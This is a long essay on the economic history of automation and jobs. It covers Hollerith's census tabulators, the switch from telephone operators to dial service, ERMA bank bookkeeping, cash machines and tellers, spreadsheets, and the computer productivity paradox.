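| Tabulating them | 5.5 hours | 55.5 hours | 44.5 hours | 10.1 and 8.1 times |
| Both stages | 78 hours | 156 hours | 189 hours | 2.0 and 2.4 times |

Hollerith tabulated eight to ten times as fast as his rivals but finished the whole job only about twice as fast, because he spent 93 percent of his time punching cards. Even with an infinitely fast tabulator, he would have finished only 2.2 times as fast as Rival A, instead of 2.0 times. The adding clerk's machine had the same limit.

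Hollerith had expected this. His 1889 paper says that the time for a census would depend on the number of clerks and how fast they could punch. Punching was also physically hard. Heide (2009), a history of punched-card systems, reports that Hollerith strained his arm in early trials with a railway conductor's punch, which could reach only the edges of the card. He designed the pantograph punch in response.

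In the census itself, a clerk with a pantograph could prepare about 500 cards a day, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. At that rate, 62 million cards took about 124,000 days of work, or a year for more than 400 clerks. The Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census* reports that an average operator could put about 7,000 cards a day through the tabulator, so running all the cards through four times took about 35,000 days of work. The Bureau also says an experienced operator could process 80 cards a minute, but that must have been in short bursts, because at that speed a day's 7,000 cards would have taken only an hour and a half.

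Punching the cards took judgement, because someone had to decide which of several hundred occupations a vague answer belonged to. In the discussion of Hollerith's London paper, Noel Humphreys, speaking from experience of the English census, said that experts should "code" the difficult returns first, so that the punching could be mechanical. Daston found the same division of labour in the *Nautical Almanac* office. Clerks transferred census answers to cards by hand for about seventy years, until the 1960 census, when an optical device began to read the forms directly.

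### How much the machines saved

Columbia University Computing History's *Herman Hollerith* claims that the machines cut a ten-year job to three months, and adds that other sources give figures from six weeks to three years for how long the job took. Writers often give that range as the time saved, probably because of a misreading. WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator*, for example, cites the Columbia page but gives the range as time saved.

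The Office began with a rough count of the population, made without punched cards, and announced the total after six weeks, according to *1890 United States census*. Scientific American's article describes the method. Operators used a keyboard with twenty numbered keys. For a family of six, they struck key 6, which added one to the dial for families of that size and six to the dial for people. A fast operator could count 50,000 names a day, so about 36 of them could count the country in six weeks.

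Other estimates differ because they measure different things. The U.S. Census Bureau says it took 18 months less to finish publishing the 1890 results than the 1880 results. The Franklin Institute puts the saving at 20 months compared with a hypothetical manual count. Infoplease's *Herman Hollerith* gives more than two years. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Herman Hollerith's Tabulating Machine*, experts had estimated that tabulation without the machines would take 13 years. But the 1880 census took seven years, and the population had since grown by a quarter, so the same work would have taken less than nine. The 13 years must therefore include extra tables or slower work.

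The 18-month figure is the most useful because it compares two actual censuses. It may understate the effect of the machines, because the 1890 census collected more data, or overstate it, because the number of staff also changed.

The claim that the machines saved $5 million has weaker support. Columbia's page gives no source for it. WETA's footnote leads to a web page by IBM, the company that grew out of Hollerith's own, and the claim can't be traced further. The sources also disagree about what the $5 million was. Salem Press describes it as a saving in labour costs, while *Herman Hollerith's Punched Card Tabulating Machine Automates the 1890 U.S. Census* describes it as the amount by which the census came in under budget.

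Hollerith's own figures rule out the simplest readings of the claim that the machines saved $5 million. The Washington office had cost $2.39 million for the 1880 census, and he calculated that the same work by the same methods would cost $3.10 million for 1890, so no machine could have saved $5 million on it. Congress had capped the whole census, apart from printing and engraving, at $6.4 million. Spending $5 million less than that would have left $1.4 million, less than half of what he expected the enumerators alone to cost. The claim could be true only if the saving was measured against the cost of compiling all the new tables by hand, work Congress would not have paid for.

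### Cheaper counting, more counting

The Office used much of the gain to produce more tables. On the first run alone, operators divided each district's population into 56 classes, based on four groups by race and parentage, two sexes and seven age bands, and also counted home ownership. Hollerith said that the methods of 1880 had made it practically impossible even to separate native-born Americans with foreign parents from the rest. According to WETA, by December 1891 the Office had published ten times as much information as it had at the same point a decade earlier.

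Demand for more census tables predated Hollerith's machines. The number of age groups had been growing for decades, and Congress had ordered some of the new racial classifications before the machines counted any census cards. Francis Walker, who ran the 1880 census, told Hollerith that tabulation could go on almost indefinitely, limited only by time and money. Cheaper counting made more tables possible, and demand kept rising. A 1902 article reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2014) describes how officials of the 1900 census faced "such a demand for further data" that they brought in new machinery again.

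Hollerith's machine could count answers quickly and correctly and so produce more tables, but it would not have prevented the errors people made in the English census of 1891. At the 1894 meeting, William Ogle recalled that this census had asked people to mark whether they were employers, employees or neither. Many marked all three, and in some trades the returns showed more employers than employees.

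Cheap labour could also compete with the machine. J. A. Baines, who had run the Indian census, told the meeting that he had drawn on a large pool of educated clerks at short notice, and that his count cost less per head than almost any other country's. He had often wished for Hollerith's machine anyway, but doubted he could have found anyone to operate it.

In Washington, nearly all the operators were women. The Census Office was temporary until 1902 and had to hire staff again for each census, so the machines changed how many clerks it hired and what they did, with card punching replacing tallying, more than they ended careers.

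### A machine that could only count

The 1890 tabulator could not add. A card moved a dial forward by one, so the machine could count blacksmiths but could not total freight charges, which differ from record to record. Columbia University Computing History's *Hollerith 1890 Census Tabulator and the evolution of the IBM punch card* reports that later models that could add opened up accounting, warehousing and shipping. By 1894, Hollerith had attached an adding device to the machine and run about five million cards that recorded amounts, such as a farm's acres and horses. He was also experimenting with railway accounts.

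Hollerith's system could count other kinds of records with a different card layout, and the army's Surgeon General was using one for health statistics before the 1890 census began. But the census tabulator worked only with census cards, according to Columbia University Computing History, and Hollerith did not introduce a wiring panel that let a machine change jobs without rebuilding until 1906. The operator still had to rewire the panel for each job, whereas later stored-program computers needed only new numbers in memory.

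Hollerith had a commercial reason to make his machine useful for other work, because his main customer needed it only once every ten years. After the 1900 census, the Census Bureau objected to his prices, went back to Pidgin's slower equipment for a time, and had its own engineer, James Powers, develop a rival machine. Powers then set up a competing company. Hollerith's firm merged with others in 1911 and took the name IBM in 1924. From 1928, its tabulators could subtract as well as add. Businesses kept using Hollerith's sorters and counters through the 1960s, according to The Franklin Institute, although the Census Bureau had installed its first electronic computer in 1951.

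## Connecting telephone calls: how switching equipment replaced operators

The tabulating machine's effect on clerks' careers is hard to measure because the Census Office hired new clerks every ten years. Automation's effect on careers is much easier to study among telephone operators. In 1920 they made up about 2 percent of all working women in the United States, and telephone companies replaced them one city at a time over several decades. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used that uneven timing to measure what happened to the operators and to the young women who would otherwise have become operators.

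### The switchboard

Every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard in a local exchange, which typically served up to 10,000 subscribers. An operator connected a call by plugging wires into the right jacks on the board. A call to another exchange went along a trunk line connecting the two exchanges and through another operator. By the 1920s the American telephone industry connected more than 65 million calls a day.

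Matching a number to a jack is a routine task, but employers also had other requirements for operators. A 1946 report by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor listed good hearing, a pleasing voice, quick hands, legible handwriting and patience with irritable customers. The job paid better than factory work but was tiring, and up to 40 percent of operators left each year. Nearly all operators were young, white, American-born women. AT&T, which ran most of the network, hired no Black operators until after 1940.

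Manual switching became harder as the network grew. The $N$th subscriber adds $N-1$ possible connections, so the total number of pairs is

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

A city with 10,000 subscribers has about 50 million possible pairs of callers, and one with 100,000 has about 5 billion. These counts exaggerate the work, since most pairs never speak to each other. The number of operators each call passes through is a better guide. Suppose subscribers are spread evenly over a city's exchanges and call one another at random, and that a call takes one operator within an exchange and two between exchanges. A call then needs one operator in a city with one exchange and an average of 1.9 in a city with ten. If the larger city has ten times as many subscribers, each making as many calls, its operators must make nineteen times as many connections.

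### The caller takes over part of the job

Inventors had a working mechanical system by the early 1890s. It used a rotary dial on the telephone and selector switches in the exchange. Each turn of the dial sent an electrical signal that moved the selectors, until they completed a circuit to the other telephone. Four digits are enough to reach any line in a full exchange of 10,000, because the first digit narrows the choice to 1,000 lines, and the next three narrow it to 100, ten and one.

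An operator listened to a caller's request and worked out which jack it meant. With automatic switching, callers supplied the number in a form the switch could act on, so the machine did not have to understand speech. They were doing the same job as a clerk who keys figures into an adding machine, except that the telephone company did not have to pay them. Callers don't seem to have lost time by it, as AT&T estimated in 1923 that mechanical switching saved an average of 2.4 seconds per call.

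The equipment could only connect local calls. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, which required more experience. The companies hired technicians, mostly men, to maintain the switches.

### Why AT&T adopted it, and why it took until 1978

AT&T began experimenting with mechanical switching in 1902 but found it no better than operators on cost or performance. In 1917 its engineers started recommending it for large cities with several exchanges, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by up to 80 percent. They advised keeping operators in smaller cities with a single exchange.

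Feigenbaum and Gross compared nearly 3,000 cities and found that population mattered far more than local labour conditions in the adoption of dial service, which suggests that high wages were not the main reason for it. Doubling a city's population raised the chance that it had dial service by 1940 by about ten percentage points, when the average chance was 13 percent. Cities with higher incomes or unionised operators were also somewhat more likely to have it, but population had nearly ten times the explanatory power of the other variables. Company records support this finding, as they describe switchboards as bottlenecks and service as getting worse. Complexity and labour costs are related, though, because complexity cost AT&T money partly by forcing it to employ more operators.

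Only 32 percent of the telephones in AT&T's system had dial service in 1930, and 60 percent in 1940. The last exchanges changed to dial service in 1978, when AT&T was already installing digital switches. The change was slow partly because the equipment paid for itself only in markets above a certain size, which fell gradually as the technology improved. Each exchange also needed two or three years of preparation, during which the company obtained regulators' approval, distributed new telephones and printed new directories. Investment then fell in the Depression, and wartime limits on copper stopped installations.

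The change, known as a cutover, took only a few minutes. Engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment, which eliminated most of the local operators' work.

### Comparing cities before and after

Regional managers decided when to automate, so similar cities changed over at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, automated in 1924, and Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, in 1939.

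Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers from an AT&T document of 1937 and from more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually changed over at once, and 261 of these had done so by 1940. They then used the complete censuses of 1910 to 1940 to estimate this equation:

$$Y_{ijt} = \beta\,\text{Post}_{it} + \zeta_{ij} + \eta_{jt} + \phi X_{ijt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

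$Y$ is an outcome, such as the percentage of women of age $j$ in city $i$ who have a job in census year $t$. $\text{Post}$ is 1 if the city has had its cutover and 0 if not. $\zeta$ removes lasting differences between cities, $\eta$ removes national changes for each age, $X$ allows larger and smaller cities to follow different trends, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The effect of the cutover is $\beta$. For example, suppose operators fell from 4 to 2 percent of young working women in a city that had its cutover, and from 4 to 3.5 percent in a similar city that did not. The effect would be a fall of 1.5 percentage points.

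The method assumes that the two groups of cities would have changed in the same way without the cutovers. Employment rates had moved similarly in both groups beforehand, which supports the assumption.

After a cutover, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover. Nationally, the total number of operators in the telephone industry fell by only 16 percent between 1930 and 1940, from 182,000 to 153,000. But the number who were young, white, American-born women fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, as companies largely closed the occupation to new entrants. The number of other operators, mostly older women, rose.

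### The young women who came next

The study is best known for finding no fall in the share of young women in work, but this result is less precise than it looks. The estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of 0.9. The cutovers removed operator jobs held by about 0.66 percent of all young women in the group, so on this estimate alone it remains possible, though unlikely, that none of the lost jobs were replaced. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020), an earlier working paper version of the study, described the results as "relatively precise zeros", a phrase the journal article does not use.

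The jobs young women took instead are better evidence. The table shows how much each job's share of young working women changed after a cutover, in percentage points.

| Job | Ages 16–25 | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant worker | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |

Shares have to add up to 100, so some of these increases would have appeared even if every woman who missed out on a switchboard job had stayed at home. But that effect would have added only about 0.18 percentage points to typing and secretarial work and 0.06 to restaurant work, much less than the actual increases.

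Typing paid about as much as operating a switchboard, and restaurant work paid less. The typical pay of the occupations held by women aged 16 to 20 fell by about 2 percent, with no detectable change for those aged 21 to 25. Data on actual wages are limited because the census first recorded wages in 1940, and Feigenbaum and Gross cannot rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

They found little support for several explanations of why employment held up. The telephone companies did not hire many young women for other work. Savings on calls are unlikely to have stimulated the economy, since telephone rates usually rose after a cutover and the time saved was less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. Other technologies of the period, such as electricity and cars, did not spread at the same times and places as the cutovers.

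That leaves reinstatement, or new demand for these workers. Most of the growth in typing and secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed such workers before. A doctor who hired a stenographer to take notes on patients, for example, was putting an old skill to a new use. The working paper also counted newspaper issues with help-wanted advertisements. After cutovers, about 20 percent more issues carried ads for typists and for waitresses, but there was no increase for stenographers or secretaries. This measure is crude. The evidence on new industries is stronger, but it does not extend to restaurant jobs, which absorbed more of the young women than typing did.

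Some of the new jobs may also have come at other women's expense. The working paper's tables show that the share of non-white women who worked in restaurants fell by a third of a percentage point. That is large compared with the average of about 1 percent, though the fall is only marginally significant. The journal article, however, found that young white women's share of these occupations did not rise, which suggests that they did not push others out.

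### The operators who lost their jobs

Following individual operators from one census to the next was harder, because most women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors, to follow 27,473 operators, about 17 percent of those they looked for.

Women with descendants interested in family history may differ from other women. Feigenbaum and Gross weighted the sample to correct for this, and found that a cutover did not affect a woman's chance of being in it. They also matched most of the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, an average of 4.7 for each operator. This let them measure how much the gap between operators and their neighbours changed when a city automated.

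The table shows that change ten years later, by the operators' age at the start. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Outcome ten years later | All | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator (points) | −8.1 | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
| Working at all (points) | −3.6 | −2.8* | −3.2* | −7.5 |
| Typical pay of occupation, if working (percent) | −5 | −6 | −6 | −3* |
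| Moved to a lower-paid group of occupations, if working (points) | +10.1 | +6.2* | +18.6 | +6.1* |

The fall of 8.1 points means operators were about a third less likely than usual to stay in the job. It would have been larger if more had planned to stay, but many women of this period left work when they married or had children, whether or not a machine had replaced them.

A cutover reduced employment most among operators over 25. It had no clear effect on whether those aged 21 to 25 were working ten years later, but it made those who were still working much more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Few operators of any age found related work. A cutover raised their chance of having another job in the telephone industry by only one percentage point, and their chance of running a switchboard for another employer by even less. Some operators, especially older ones, moved away.

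Feigenbaum and Gross's regression supports a pay gap of only 5 or 6 percent between operators who went through a cutover and those who did not. Their text suggests a gap of 13 percent, because it describes a fall of 5 percent for the first group and a rise of 8 percent for the second. Operators in cities without cutovers ended up in occupations that paid 8 percent more than their neighbours' occupations, and a cutover removed most of that advantage. Because the study measures the typical pay of each occupation, it does not capture pay cuts among operators who kept doing the same kind of work.

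A 1933 Women's Bureau survey covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after they were displaced, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found work in other industries, including shops, offices and factories, and 27 had done neither. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and then earned less, even though the companies had asked local businesses to help them find work.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the difference between the two groups to experience. Older operators had spent years learning skills that suddenly had no use, while a girl still at school could train as a typist. She may also have had warning, since newspapers announced cutovers in advance. However, the finding for new entrants, unlike the one for older operators, is an average for a whole city. It does not show that each young woman did as well as she would have at a switchboard, and the move into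 restaurant work suggests that some did not.

### Where the young did worse

The effect on young women's employment differed between cities. The working paper divided the cities into quarters, first by the share of jobs in manufacturing in 1910 and then by how far retail sales fell between 1929 and 1933, a measure of how hard the Depression hit. The table shows the net change in the share of young women at work, in percentage points, calculated by adding the published estimates.

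| Quarter of cities | By manufacturing share | By severity of the Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Second | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Third | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Highest | −0.6 | −2.0 |

Manufacturing mostly employed men, so factory towns may have had less new work for young women. In the most industrial quarter of cities, the net fall of 0.6 points is nearly as large as the loss of operator jobs, as if nothing had replaced them. The average of about zero across all cities depends heavily on gains in the least industrial quarter. The standard errors are above one point, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

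The Depression result is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. The 2-point fall is about three times the number of operator jobs that disappeared, so dial switching can hardly have caused all of it. The regression does not appear to include separate employment trends for cities hit hard by the Depression, so the slump may explain some of the fall. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret the result as showing that employers with few customers don't find new uses for typists, which is still plausible.

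### If the machine could also type

Dial telephones replaced operators but not typists, so young women who could no longer become operators could find other work. The result may not apply to a machine that automates a broader range of jobs.

Typing, stenographic and secretarial jobs employed 11.6 percent of young working women on average, about four times as many as the switchboards. The cutovers removed about half of the operators' average share, a loss of 1.5 percentage points. If machines had also removed half of the typing, stenographic and secretarial jobs, the total loss would have been about 7.5 points. Restaurants employed about 4 percent of young working women, and would have had to employ nearly 12 percent to take in all the women who lost these jobs.

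This calculation is a stress test, not a forecast. It leaves out any jobs that cheaper typing might have created. Secretaries also do more than type, so some of their work would have survived. The calculation ignores wages too, which could have fallen until employers found other uses for the women. But then young women would have kept their jobs by accepting lower pay, a much less comforting result than the one Feigenbaum and Gross found.

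Reinstatement would also have been weaker. The doctor who wanted notes on his patients hired a stenographer because only a person could take them. If a machine could have taken them, he would have bought the machine instead.

Feigenbaum and Gross are more optimistic about applying their result to the present. They argue that the forces involved don't depend on the period, that few single technologies today threaten an occupation as large as telephone operation, and that most current automation will arrive more slowly than a cutover, which gives young people time to choose other careers. That time helps only if there are other careers that the machine can't take over, which is much less certain for young workers in jobs exposed to AI than it was for a would-be operator in 1930.

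Moving to another town would have helped less, too. An operator who lost her job in Lawrence in 1924 could look for work at a switchboard in Lowell, which kept its operators for another fifteen years. Workers replaced by a program that every office can install in the same year have no such town to move to.

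## Clerical work: bank ledgers, cash machines and spreadsheets

Many young women who might once have become telephone operators took office jobs instead, and within a generation computers had reached the office too. Banks were among the first to use computers for clerical work, because the banks had more paper than their staff could handle. Americans wrote 4 billion cheques in 1943 and were expected to write 14 billion in 1960, according to TIME's *The Machines Take Over*, an article on the Bank of America from about 1960.

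A bank's bookkeepers entered, or "posted", each cheque and deposit to the customer's account. According to a 1993 history of automation at the Bank of America, quoted by the technology blogger Ernie Smith (2017), at least seven people in a branch of forty were full-time clerical workers, mostly women between 18 and 24. They sorted paper, ran an adding machine and bundled cheques, and in some areas turnover reached 100 percent a year. An experienced bookkeeper could post 245 accounts an hour, according to *Banking automation* by SRI, the research institute that designed the bank's bookkeeping machine. The bank was gaining 23,000 accounts a month, and some branches had to close by two in the afternoon to finish the day's posting.

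### How ERMA handled a cheque

In 1950 the bank asked the institute, then called the Stanford Research Institute, to study what became ERMA, the Electronic Recording Machine, Accounting. Cheques were blank forms that anyone could use, and the bank filed accounts by name, so every new customer disturbed the order of the list. Some of the institute's most important advice was to number the accounts and print the number on each customer's cheques, and the bank agreed. This was an example of Herbert Simon's idea that control over the surroundings can replace flexibility, since a machine that can read a number doesn't have to recognise a signature.

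The engineers printed the numbers in magnetic ink, which contains particles of iron oxide. A reader magnetises the ink and passes it under a head, which produces a signal that varies with the amount of ink beneath it. They shaped the ten digits so that each produces a different signal but people can still read them. Rubber stamps, dirt and creases interfered with optical readers but not with the magnetic one.

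They tried these numerals on traveller's cheques. The last of the eleven digits in each cheque's number made their sum a multiple of nine, so the machine could detect mistakes. If the reader took a 3 for an 8, the total would be off by five and the machine would set the cheque aside. The test catches any single wrong digit except a 0 read as a 9, or the reverse, but it can't detect two digits that have changed places. Stanford Research Institute's *A Machine to Perform the Bookkeeping of Checking Accounts* (2023), an online copy of a booklet from about 1955, reports that fewer than one cheque in 100,000 got through with a wrong number in the developer's own laboratory tests.

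The booklet follows a $19 cheque from a fictional customer, Harold Brown. An operator typed 19.00 on a keyboard and dropped the cheque into a slot, where the machine read the account number. It looked up Brown's balance on a magnetic drum, a rotating cylinder that served as memory, and checked for a stop-payment order or a hold on part of his money. If it found neither, it subtracted $19 and recorded the new balance. Each item took half a second on average. If the cheque would have overdrawn the account, a light came on and the supervisor sent the cheque to Brown's branch for a decision. The machine later copied the transaction to magnetic tape, and at the end of the month it calculated the service charge and printed his statement.

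The bank returned cheques to the customers who had written them, so it also had to sort them by account. A separate machine did this one digit at a time, starting with the last. For example, sorting cheques for accounts 27, 14 and 21 by the last digit puts them in the order 21, 14, 27. Sorting that pile by the first digit gives 14, 21, 27, because cheques in the same compartment stay in order and 21 was already ahead of 27. Brown's five-digit number needed five passes, at ten cheques a second.

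People still had to read the amount of each cheque, because customers wrote it by hand.

The prototype could only keep bank accounts, because its engineers had wired the procedures into it. The institute's history describes it as reliable and accurate, but Spicer (2023) writes in *ERMA Can Do It!* that it never fully worked reliably. General Electric, which won the contract to manufacture the system, reused little or none of the prototype and built the production version around a general-purpose stored-program computer. Only the reader, the sorter and the software were specific to bank ledgers. The bank received the first production system in 1959, and by 1966 twelve regional centres served all but 21 of its 900 branches.

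### What ERMA saved

Pantelidou reports in *ERMA*, the summary of a historical paper, that the production system processed 550 accounts a minute. That is 33,000 an hour, about 135 times the pace of an experienced bookkeeper. (Spicer also writes that ERMA sped up cheque processing by 80 percent, which doesn't fit his own figures.) Yet the bank's president, Clark Beise, told TIME that the system saved an estimated 30 percent of the cost of handling cheques. As with Hollerith's tabulator, the machine depended on a slower step, in which an operator printed the amount on every cheque in magnetic ink. The bank also had to pay for the computers. Beise had championed the project, so even 30 percent may be too high.

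Pantelidou writes that ERMA replaced 2,500 bookkeepers, mostly women. An independent estimate gives a similar number. When the bank introduced the prototype, TIME's *Friend ERMA* reported that nine operators could handle 50,000 accounts and replace 50 workers, or one worker for every thousand accounts. According to Spicer, ERMA was handling 2.3 million accounts by 1961, which at that rate would have taken 2,300 workers.

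It is less clear how many people lost their jobs. The bank at first kept its bookkeepers on to check the machine's work, then eliminated the checking jobs. Turnover was so high that managers could have shed most of the staff by not hiring replacements, but none of these accounts records what happened to the women. The bank also grew. Pantelidou argues that paperwork had been limiting the opening of new branches and that ERMA allowed the bank to expand again, adding 238. Some of the new work was in the computer department. According to a history kept with the Stanford Research Institute booklet at the Computer History Museum, 34 experienced bank officers applied to train as programmers and the bank chose four.

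### Cash machines and tellers

New bank branches needed tellers, the staff who serve customers at the counter. American banks began installing cash machines around 1970, and by the late 2010s the country had more than 500,000 of them, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*. The machines took over the teller's best-known task, but the economist James Bessen found that the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly as they spread, according to Conversable Economist's summary of his data, *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015).

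Bessen's explanation is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. He estimated that a branch in an average urban market needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Total employment is the number of branches multiplied by the tellers in each:

$$\frac{13}{20} \times 1.43 \approx 0.93$$

On these figures, new branches replaced most but not quite all of the lost jobs. Branches would have had to increase by 54 percent to keep the number of urban teller jobs level, so any national rise must have come partly from somewhere else. Some of the branch growth would probably have happened without cash machines, because states had been relaxing limits on branch banking and a federal law of 1994 let banks open branches across state lines.

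According to Bessen, the remaining tellers' work shifted from handling cash toward dealing with customers, because a teller who knew a customer could help sell profitable financial services.

That work depended on customers visiting branches, and mobile banking gave them less reason to. The Check 21 Act of 2003 helped make it possible to deposit a cheque by photographing it, and the phone reads the same magnetic-ink characters that the institute designed for ERMA. Customers now do the scanning themselves, unpaid, just as telephone subscribers took over the dialling.

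The number of bank branches in the United States peaked at 90,783 in 2009 and had fallen 12 percent by 2020, according to Keil and Ongena (2024), in *The demise of branch banking*. Brookings noted that there were slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, a comparison that hides the decline after the peak. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the number of tellers fell by more than a third, from about 560,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023, so surviving branches lost tellers too. Keil and Ongena associate branch closures with mergers and weak banks as well as with mobile banking.

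Cash machines helped bank tellers because they made branches cheaper to run, banks wanted more branches, and every branch still needed some tellers. Phones then reduced the need for branches. People often cite the teller case as proof that automation doesn't destroy jobs, but the tellers' gains depended on banks wanting more branches.

### What the spreadsheet recalculated

A spreadsheet was originally a large sheet of ruled paper on which accountants laid out budgets. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released the first electronic version for personal computers, VisiCalc, in 1979. Each cell of its grid holds either a number or a formula that refers to other cells. When the user changes a number, the program recalculates the figures that depend on it.

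Suppose a shop expects to sell $10,000 of goods in January and 2 percent more each month after that. The goods cost 60 percent of sales and the rent is $2,500 a month, so the year's profit is $23,648. The owner then wants to know the profit if sales grow by 3 percent a month instead. On paper, a clerk has to rework sales, costs and profit for eleven months and then the three totals, which makes 36 figures. In a spreadsheet, the owner changes one cell and sees the new profit, $26,768. This makes it practical to try twenty growth rates, which few owners would have paid a clerk to do.

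The spreadsheet also let people program a computer without writing code. An accountant who could state a calculation could automate it, so setting up a new task took minutes. But the user still had to know the rule, and a wrong formula produced wrong answers just as quickly. In 2013, economists found that an influential study of government debt had left five countries out of an average because its spreadsheet formula covered too few rows.

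In 2015 the American radio programme *Planet Money* reported that the United States had about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks than in 1980, and about 600,000 more accountants. One would expect this if cheaper arithmetic raised the demand for people who decide what to calculate and interpret the results. But spreadsheets don't explain the whole change, because dedicated accounting software took over much of the clerks' posting, and the economy and tax rules also grew. The new accounting jobs went largely to people who had not been clerks, since accounting usually requires a degree and bookkeeping doesn't.

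### Measuring tasks across the whole workforce

In their 2003 study, which supplied the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks, Autor, Levy and Murnane tested whether the same pattern held for the whole American workforce. Because job titles don't reveal what people do at work, they used the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, whose examiners had rated thousands of jobs on the abilities and activities each required. They chose five of these ratings to represent five kinds of task and combined them with census and survey data on how many people held each job.

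They then placed each job on a scale from 0 to 100 according to where it would have ranked among the jobs of 1960. This makes the 1960 average 50, and a later rise means people had moved into jobs that used more of that task. The table shows how far the averages moved between 1970 and 1998.

| Kind of task | Rating that stands for it | Change, in centiles |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematics required | +6.8 |
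| Nonroutine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |

The fifth kind, nonroutine manual work, also declined. The ratings are only rough measures of each kind of work. Surgery requires finger dexterity, for example, but is not routine.

Routine work shrank most in the industries that adopted computers fastest. The economists could also measure how tasks changed within occupations, because the Labor Department had revised its job ratings between 1977 and 1991. They estimated that shifts in tasks explain about 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates from 1970 to 1998, and that changes within occupations account for almost half of that effect. The evidence is correlational, so other features of the industries that bought computers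 could have contributed. But the pattern appeared within industries, occupations and education groups, which rules out many of the simpler alternative explanations.

### Which of the 2003 judgements failed

The study also classified tasks by how computers could affect them. It predicted that computers would substantially replace people in calculation, record-keeping and repetitive customer service, such as bank tellers' work. That was a good judgement about tellers' tasks, although the number of tellers was holding up at the time. The study predicted that computers would assist people, without replacing them, in testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuasion and management. It predicted little effect on truck driving and cleaning.

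Some of these judgements have proved wrong. The economists' example of a scrawled cheque that only a person could decipher was already out of date when they used it. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, published by Yann LeCun and colleagues in 1998, had described a commercial system that read several million cheques a day. The system used neural networks that learned from examples of handwriting, so nobody had to write rules for recognising a badly formed 7. ERMA had still needed an operator to read the handwriting.

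Driving in city traffic was another of their examples, and companies now run driverless taxis in several American cities, although only in areas they have prepared for.

The 2003 prediction that computers would complement experts has partly failed for diagnosis. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written descriptions of patients. The language model GPT-4, working alone, scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with their usual reference sources. Doctors who could consult the model did hardly better than those who couldn't. But somebody had already examined the patients and written up the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

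Language models also draft legal documents, but not always reliably. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The predictions about managing people and cleaning have held up best.

### Why the gains took so long

Computers had taken over a great deal of clerical work by the 1980s, so economists expected labour productivity, or output per hour worked, to grow faster. In American business outside farming, it had grown by nearly 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973. From 1973 to 1995, while firms were buying computers in large numbers, it grew by only about 1.5 percent a year. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This mismatch became known as the productivity paradox.

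One explanation is that there were still too few computers to matter, and Nordhaus's figures for computing's small share of the capital stock support it. Another is that the statistics missed some of the gains. Until 1999 the national accounts estimated part of banks' output from the hours their employees worked. By that method, a cash machine that let each teller serve twice as many customers would not have raised measured productivity.

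The economic historian Paul David offered a third explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by comparing the computer with the electric generator. A factory of the 1890s typically had one large steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines. When they first switched to electricity, many owners replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shafts, so they saved relatively little.

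The larger gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one machine without stopping the others. This required new factories and engineers who knew how to plan them, and few owners would scrap a working plant for a new one. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half around 1920. Manufacturing productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened.

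ERMA fits David's account well. The Bank of America had to number its accounts, redesign its cheques and move bookkeeping from its branches to regional centres. It also benefited from the common standard that the American Bankers Association adopted in 1956, because the machine could not process cheques from other banks unless they were printed with magnetic ink. The first production system came nine years after the first study.

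Better evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt's *Computing Productivity* (2003), a broader study of 527 large American companies between 1987 and 1994. Measured over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as their cost would suggest. Measured over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt inferred that firms were also gradually investing in new processes and training, which didn't appear in their accounts as computer spending. Well-run firms may have bought more computers, but that alone would not explain why the effect was larger over longer periods.

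David's analogy is weaker evidence for how long the delay should last. Half of factory power was still not electric in 1920, so slow adoption, rather than the time needed to reorganise factories, could explain much of the lag. Two technologies are also too few to show that a forty-year delay is normal.

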